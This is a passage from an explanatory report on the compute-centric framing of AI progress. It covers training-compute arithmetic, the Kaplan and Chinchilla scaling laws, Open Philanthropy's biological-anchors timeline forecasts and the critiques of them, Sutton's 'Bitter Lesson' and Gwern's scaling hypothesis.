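# Compute-centric framing of AI progress: origins, measurement, influence and objections

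## What the compute-centric framing claims

The compute-centric framing is a way of explaining and forecasting progress in artificial intelligence by tracking how much computation goes into training AI models and how efficiently the training methods turn that computation into performance. People who use the framing call the product of these two quantities effective compute, and they try to estimate from its growth when AI systems will reach a given capability. The idea has roots in the 1970s but took its present shape in 2020 and 2021, when Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, published several reports on when very powerful AI might arrive. Forecasters, AI companies and legislators now routinely use its units.

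### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. In this report, FLOP always refers to a total number of operations. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and people often confuse the two.

A language model consists of a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Text is entered as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI* gives an average of about four tokens for every three English words. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to shape the model for use. Training compute is the total FLOP used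 in both stages, which the developer performs once for each model. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model, and it grows with each query.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the standard estimate of training compute. Running one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice that. This makes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, so that

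C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built Chinchilla to use the same training compute as an older DeepMind model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The rule's estimate is within about 2% of that figure. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is an eighth too low. The rule omits some computation, including part of the work of relating each token to the others in a long text, but errors of this size hardly matter in arguments about factors of ten.

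### What the scaling laws say

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its training compute, size and data. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as a smooth power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and compute) as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used well, cuts the loss by about 11%. The curves held over a range of more than a factor of a million. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. Growing the model while holding the data fixed, or the reverse, brought diminishing returns.

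Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should favour a larger model over more training text. They estimated that with ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on roughly 300 billion tokens each, though the largest had three times as many parameters as the smallest.

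Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question with over 400 training runs and attacked it in three ways. They took models of fixed size and varied the length of training. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of the model within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, the third is the penalty for too little training data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model and its training text should each be about three times as large. At the scale of these models, the optimal ratio is roughly 20 tokens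 per parameter. By these estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens (the paper gives 3.7 trillion in one place and 4.2 trillion in another), more than twelve times as many as GPT-3 was.

Much of the disagreement came from how training runs were scheduled. Training usually shrinks the parameter adjustments gradually, on a schedule fixed in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run and read off losses along the way. A run halfway through a long schedule does worse than a run whose schedule ends at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off changes slightly as models grow.

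Chinchilla tested this correction. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed in March 2022. The result supports the correction, though the evidence at this scale comes from just two models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also disputes the original paper's confidence intervals, one of which runs only from 0.454 to 0.455.

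Developers no longer keep to 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, uses a quarter of the compute to produce each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes small models that developers train far past the ratio so that they are cheap to serve.

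### Four premises

A forecast in this style needs four premises.

- P1: Capability rises predictably with training compute when model and data grow together.
- P2: Better algorithms act as a multiplier on compute.
- P3: Compute, spending and that multiplier grow at rates that forecasters can extrapolate.
- P4: Forecasters can estimate, or at least bound, the effective compute needed for a given capability in advance.

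The argument can be drawn as a graph with two lines. P3 gives a rising line, the effective compute available to the largest project each year, and P4 gives a level line, the amount some capability requires. The forecast is the year in which the lines cross. P2 allows hardware and ideas to be plotted on the same axis, and P1 is the reason to expect the capability to arrive when the lines cross.

P1 has the best evidence, with one gap. The scaling laws predict loss, which matters only as a proxy for practical performance, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) points out that it is a poor proxy. Chinchilla's exam results suggest that loss predicts performance well in aggregate but less reliably for particular skills. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

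*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, plots capability as a rising curve against training compute. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left. If today's methods need a tenth of the compute that a reference year's methods needed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today counts as 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. This single number is exact only if the curve shifts by the same factor at every level of capability, which may be false.

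P3 relies on trends continuing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Small differences in such rates greatly change the forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy in effect assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. A millionfold increase takes about eleven years at Cotra's rate and under six at the higher one.

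P4 is the weakest. Nobody has trained an AI system that transforms the world economy, so there is no measurement to extrapolate from, and Cotra turned to biology for substitutes. The central estimates in that report, as Epoch AI summarises them, run from about 10²⁸ FLOP (the computation one human brain does while growing up) to about 10⁴¹ FLOP (the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history). This range is very wide, but effective compute would cross it in thirteen years if it grew tenfold a year. For as long as growth stays that fast, even large errors in the estimated requirement shift the forecast date by relatively few years, so P4 depends on P3 more heavily than it first appears to.

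One can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, a company deciding how large to make its next model must assume P1 but very little of P4.

### Before 2020

The roboticist Hans Moravec was arguing for a version of P4 in the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the mainframe he worked on could not manage even simple stereoscopic vision in real time, so he concluded that the whole nervous system must be far out of reach. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theory, joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. People who argue about the framing today still disagree over whether AI is held back by computing power or by theory.

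Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from a part whose function engineers understood. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) compares the retina's detection of edges and motion to computer vision programs doing similar work, which required 1,000 million instructions per second. He took the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second, up from his estimates of 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble hardware to match the brain in about ten years. By the late 1990s, with no such effort in sight, he expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2030.

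Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, ran the same calculation in 2005 with different inputs. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicts that this much computing power would be available for $1,000 around 2023. It also gives a figure a thousand times higher for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that whether the software would exist was more controversial than the hardware.

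Both men estimated the speed needed to run a mind. Neither estimate accounts for the compute needed to train one or for better algorithms. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) provided some early figures on algorithmic improvement. She collected performance records for logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, optimisation software and machine learning, and where she could, she subtracted the share of improvement that came from faster hardware. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. These results give some support to P2 and P3. Grace warned that people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast, so her figures are probably too high.

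OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shifted the focus from the speed of a brain to the total compute used in a training run. OpenAI argued that the compute used to train a single model was the figure most likely to track how powerful the best models are, ahead of chip speed or data centre capacity. The analysis reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI later judged that trend too steep and found signs that it was already breaking when OpenAI published it, but training compute remained in use as a measure.

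OpenAI named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and singled out compute as "unusually quantifiable". Few researchers hold the stronger view that compute alone causes progress, which readers sometimes take from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". P2 contradicts that view, and so does the fact that Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same amount of compute. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. That is about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 75,000 times less than Chinchilla used.

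One of Cotra's reasons for putting compute at the centre, according to Epoch AI's summary, is that many of the algorithms behind deep learning had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers could afford to run them at scale. This is evidence that compute was the bottleneck. Another reason is that compute has a standard unit and algorithms do not. That is a good reason to start by measuring compute, but it is not evidence that compute matters most.

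### Why a grant-maker wanted dates

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had funded AI safety work for a decade (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

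Money that a funder like Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety can't go to malaria vaccines or cleaner air, and the case for spending it on AI safety depends partly on how soon the danger arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and announced that its risks would be a major priority that year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he added that if he thought the chance of such AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still fund the area but would rank it lower.

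At the time, he estimated a chance of more than 10% by 2036, according to Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. A figure like that can justify entering a field, but it is much less useful for deciding how fast to spend or whether to back research that will take fifteen years to produce results. For those decisions, a funder needs probabilities for different years and a way to tell which assumptions they depend on.

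## How the 2020–2021 reports turned AI timelines into a compute calculation

To get those probabilities, Open Philanthropy's researchers asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody could afford it. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer must run to do what a brain does. Ajeya Cotra used that speed to estimate how much computation training would require, and from that she derived a range of dates. A year later, Tom Davidson tried a method that doesn't start from a computation requirement.

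### The speed of a brain

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

Carlsmith most trusts the method of counting the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On his preferred estimates, a neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of how one arriving spike affects the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the model leaves something out. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. This range also covers quite detailed models of what makes a neuron fire, and he thinks it plausibly covers learning too. He expects the brain's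 slower chemical signals and other mechanisms to add little to the total, even if they matter to thought.

Carlsmith also repeated Moravec's calculation from the retina. Scaling up Moravec's figure by a factor of 10³ to 10⁶ gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion (it can anticipate movement, for example), and the neural networks that best predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Scaling up those figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his signal-counting range is too low. Of his other two methods, one uses the brain's energy consumption, which sets an upper limit because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The other uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate.

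Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do.

In 2020, a $10,000 chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, about $100,000 of these chips already matched a brain's arithmetic speed, but the right software was missing. In machine learning, the software comes from training, which means running the system a very large number of times. For example, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 5 million games.

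### From running a brain to training one

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Holding the methods fixed let her add later improvements as a separate multiplier, as P2 permits. She counted a model trained in 2020 as "transformative" if it would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

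For most of her anchors, training compute comes from a formula:

C ≈ F × H × 1,700 × N^0.8

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. N is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × N^0.8 is the number of data points the model needs, extrapolated from existing machine learning. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback with every token, whereas a model learning to run a company might have to wait years for it.

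Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and she used that ratio to estimate N ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

She used the formula to explain why nobody had yet trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Such a model might be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10¹¹ and N = 3 × 10⁹, and would need about an hour of play per data point. The formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which is a lot to spend on a model that plays video games. This result is consistent with the absence of such a model, but it is weak support for the formula, because high cost can explain the absence of almost anything.

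H is the largest uncertainty. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible, and C rises in proportion to H. Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to master the video game StarCraft, while professional players need a few years. A model that automates science would have to learn new fields about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so they would have to train the model to learn. Evolution shaped that ability in animals over generations lasting months or years, so each data point in the training might have to last that long too.

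Other considerations shorten the horizon. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its final result. A long task may split into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system beat strong players at the video game Dota, in which a match lasts about 20 minutes, after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It won largely because its tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

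### Six anchors

Cotra split the range of horizons into three neural network anchors and added three more from biology. The medians below are her estimates of the compute required with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
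| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | All six are too low | – | 10% |

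The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude because evolution gives babies a head start and machines need far more examples than people. She then discounted low values for this and every other anchor. Training AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, and she reasoned that if transformative AI needed only that much or a little more, some company would surely have found out. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

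For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation that all nervous systems together typically performed each second. She assumed that the typical ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at once. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor, the oddest of them, starts from the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes. Evolution found the brain by searching through genomes, so a training run might need only enough long-horizon experience to train about that many parameters. Cotra herself pointed out the difficulty that a mouse's genome is about the same size as ours. By the same reasoning, the video game learner should have cost only a few million dollars, but researchers had tried and failed to build one.

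Cotra gave the most weight to the medium horizon. Putting her central values into the formula with a horizon of nine hours gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. She used probability distributions instead, and her median was somewhat lower. She then combined the six distributions by weight into what she called the 2020 training computation requirements distribution. For the remaining 10%, she assumed that no transformative AI would arrive this century.

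### From a requirement to a date

Cotra combined this distribution with three forecasts. In Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years (slower than the rate Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured for image recognition), up to a limit that varies by anchor. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until it hits 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

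The medium-horizon anchor has a median training requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run that size would have cost roughly $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual economic output. If the price of compute and the FLOP requirement both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls fourfold in that time and reaches about $500 billion by 2044. Forecast spending reaches that level at about the same time, close to its ceiling of 1% of GDP, so on this estimate transformative AI becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

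The full model gives a later date because it also puts weight on the long-horizon and evolution anchors and on the chance that every anchor is too low. Its median is 2052, with about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found cheaper routes by then.

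In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the method the biggest input to his timelines that did not rest on trusting other people's judgement. The method also assumes that a model can get a huge number of tries at the task it is being trained to do. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that someone must arrange this in addition to paying for the compute, and that it could be prohibitively hard for something like scientific research.

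### Which input the date depends on

If the largest project has ten orders of magnitude less effective compute than it needs, and its effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the gap will close in 10 / log₁₀(g) years.

At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that the Open Philanthropy reports in effect assumed, the gap closes in 18 years. At the 10.7-fold growth in the later data, it closes in under ten. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took both rates from a 2025 review by John Crox, who based the higher one on Epoch AI's data and projections. (Confusingly, 3.6 is also the growth in physical compute within Crox's corrected figure, with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency making up the rest.)

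By the same formula, a gap of seven orders of magnitude takes about 12.6 years to close at the slower rate, the same time as a gap of thirteen at the faster rate. Underestimating growth by this much therefore shifted the date as much as using an anchor that overestimated the requirement a millionfold.

Most of the error came from one input, efficiency growth, which Alexander puts at 30% a year in the reports and 200% in the later data. Changing only that input raises g from 3.6 to about 8.3 and shortens the wait from 18 years to 11. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on it than on any of the other three main parts of her model.

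Growth isn't constant in reality or in Cotra's forecast. Her inputs for the years just after 2025 multiply out to growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same gap would take about 25 years to close. Spending also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. The comparison therefore shows where a forecaster's effort would have been most useful, but not when transformative AI will arrive.

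According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist had already complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue, and that she had worked hardest on the wrong parts. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, since hardware prices fell roughly as Cotra expected, but right that one or two trend estimates decided the answer. nostalgebraist had mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only in passing.

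Cotra's model gave very different dates when other forecasters' trends were used. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's requirements distribution but replaced her trends with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic than Cotra about efficiency, although their question covered only image recognition. With their inputs the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because spending grew more slowly. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023.

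Others, including Cotra herself, moved the date earlier. She revised her median to 2040 in 2022. Marius Hobbhahn reran her code with different inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and later settled on a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for key trends, when it could have used probability distributions as it did for the anchors.

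### Are the anchors arbitrary?

The unadjusted biological figures run from 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's method, notes that a pessimist could say a range of seventeen orders of magnitude hardly constrains anything. Cotra's adjustments don't inspire much more confidence. She described the three orders of magnitude she added to the lifetime anchor as somewhat arbitrary. She saw ways to beat natural selection but left the evolution anchor unchanged, partly to correct roughly for computation she might have missed.

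Alexander changed several inputs to see how much they affected the forecast. He raised the weight on the lifetime anchor, lowered the weight on the genome anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of its original value and altered the trends. These changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

The test is weaker than it looks, because some of his changes make the date earlier and others make it later. He made a better case later, in the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, where he argued that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

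Hadshar, on the other hand, calls the model very sensitive to the requirements distribution. Both can be right, because the sensitivity depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about three years. Under the superforecasters' trends, it only doubles each year, and the same error moves the date by ten years. Even if errors in individual anchors cancel out, the date will still be wrong if the whole set is centred in the wrong place.

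Alexander thinks events have begun to narrow the range. He rules out the shortest horizon because AI systems now complete many tasks that take people hours, according to measurements by the research organisation METR, yet transformative AI hasn't arrived. That inference is shaky because METR measures the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns how long each piece of training experience must be. She had allowed that a model trained on short horizons might handle long tasks.

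A more fundamental worry is that the anchors could measure the wrong thing. Alexander's 2022 review imagines a Victorian who wants to predict when spaceships will be built. The Moon travels through space, so the Victorian takes its size as an anchor, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners to that size, and arrives at 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, similarly argued that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for us to learn much about one from the other.

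Cotra's defence is that compute and understanding can substitute for each other to some extent. With no understanding at all, researchers could in principle rerun evolution, and each good idea reduces the computation needed. This defence supports the anchors much better as upper limits than as estimates, and Karnofsky uses them as limits in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the weaknesses critics had raised but still finds the method useful. He considers the evolution anchor very conservative, since machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. Cotra gives the example of AlphaStar, which could do far more than the first animals with neurons, even though its whole training run used less computation than she attributes to one second of evolution.

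An upper limit on the compute needed gives an upper limit on the date only if the trends hold. A training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would have cost $10²⁴ in 2020. The full fall in hardware prices that Cotra projects would reduce that to $10¹⁸, while 1% of American GDP in 2100, at her growth rate of 3% a year, would be about $2 trillion. Better algorithms would have to reduce the cost by a further factor of 500,000. So Karnofsky's reply answers the complaint about arbitrary anchors better than it answers nostalgebraist's. It can support the view that transformative AI this century is a serious possibility, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to plan for 2035 or 2055.

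### Counting attempts

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, "Semi-informative priors", treats the search for AGI as a series of attempts, all of which have failed so far, and calculates the chance that the next one will succeed. This method doesn't require first estimating how much compute AGI needs. If the first attempt had a 1 in m chance of success, then after n failures the next has a 1 in (m + n) chance, which falls with each failure but never reaches zero.

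The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. If each calendar year since 1956, when AI began as a field, is one attempt, and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%. But a year when a handful of people worked on AI should count for less than a year of enormous investment, so Davidson also counted attempts by the amount of work researchers did and by compute.

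In the compute version, an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. If the increase is 1%, a tenfold rise contains 231 attempts. When compute grows quickly, a few years can contain as many attempts as several earlier decades, and the probability of AGI in those years rises accordingly. This version keeps P3 and uses compute in the forecast without a biological estimate of how much compute AGI would require. The forecaster still has to choose the chance of success on the first attempt, which is as much a matter of judgement as Cotra's weights.

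## The bitter lesson as an argument for counting compute

Choosing to count compute is also a judgement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made the best-known argument for it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

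### Four cases and a falling price

Sutton's first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The pattern repeated in Go about 20 years later, when the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

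In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Many entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and they lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Deep learning later did better still, with more computation and even less human knowledge. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks now perform far better, and Sutton says they use only certain kinds of invariance and convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

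His explanation is the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially. Researchers usually work as if they will always have the computers they have now, and on a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. The argument can be set out like this:

- Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
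- Some general methods, mainly search and learning, keep improving as computation grows.
- Methods that rely on human knowledge of the task help at first, then level off and even hold back further progress.
- Therefore, general methods that exploit computation win in the long run.

The third premise, which is partly about how researchers behave, is the most contestable. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time, that researchers become attached to the one they have invested in, and that hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

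### From a ranking to a forecast

Sutton ranks two kinds of method, but a forecaster can't use that ranking to work out how much compute a result will need or what year it will arrive. Someone who drew the lesson from Kasparov's defeat would have expected search and learning to win at Go eventually, but couldn't have known whether that would take five years or fifty.

It is also hard to tell in advance which methods will keep scaling. Hidden Markov models were among the winning methods in the 1970s but then lost to deep learning, so a forecaster who extrapolated their progress would have been tracking a method that researchers later abandoned. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) takes Sutton's essay to imply that the only work left is to scale up compute and data. That goes further than the essay does, because researchers still have to find the methods worth scaling.

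Sutton's four cases also leave a gap, because each applies general methods to a single kind of task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes engineers' knowledge of a domain from a system's focus on it. As scaling continues, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system will still benefit from focusing on proteins. Success at chess or speech is therefore weak evidence of how much compute a system would need to do most human work.

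To forecast a date from Sutton's argument, a forecaster has to add P1, that capability rises predictably with training compute, and P4, that one can estimate how much compute a given capability requires. Cotra shares Sutton's view that old algorithms often succeeded only once enough compute was available. But she takes her scaling assumptions from machine learning experiments and her estimates of required compute from biology, so her calculation doesn't depend on his essay.

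Sutton's argument also fits awkwardly with P2, the premise that better algorithms act as a multiplier on compute. In his account, the knowledge-based method is ahead on small computers and behind on large ones, so the two performance curves cross, and no single multiplier can describe the difference between them.

### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen supplied some of the missing premises in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI released GPT-3. The essay distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks. The weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, holds that researchers still have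 to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, though each piece can then be made very large. Compute is essential in both versions, but forecasters can leave undiscovered algorithms out of their calculations only if the strong version is true.

Gwern's case for the strong version starts with how a model learns to predict text. It first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. After that, its remaining errors are rare and hard to fix. If a model guesses "he" or "she" at random, a human reader will find its mistakes obvious, but correcting them lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that a model could match them only by getting right everything they get right, including cause and effect and other people's motives.

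This argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training would ever reach that loss. Gwern admits that he had never found it convincing by itself, since reaching that loss might have taken more text than exists or a different architecture. GPT-3 persuaded him because its loss kept falling along the predicted curve. In a May 2022 follow-up, he wrote that the curves had still not bent.

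He then extrapolated the curve and estimated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. He said he didn't know what new capabilities that would bring, and knew of nobody who did. P1 requires a way to convert loss into capability, and he had only a way to convert compute into loss. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to get closer to predicting capability by projecting benchmark scores from the eight model sizes OpenAI had tested.

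Gwern relied for dates on Moravec, who projected that compute would be cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human ones in the 2020s. This is P4 again, based on a comparison with brains. Gwern links to Sutton's essay, but neither the dates nor the loss curve comes from it.

*larger language models may disappoint you* lays out the same case as a numbered argument, starting from the premise that loss will keep falling, and rejects its conclusion. The post predicts that bigger models will be useful without being "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little will come of their abstract reasoning. This prediction has held up poorly. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, report that a language model working in a simple loop proved eight mathematical statements listed as open in a public collection. But the result also depended on advances made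 after GPT-3, so scale alone doesn't explain it.

### The knowledge that people still put in

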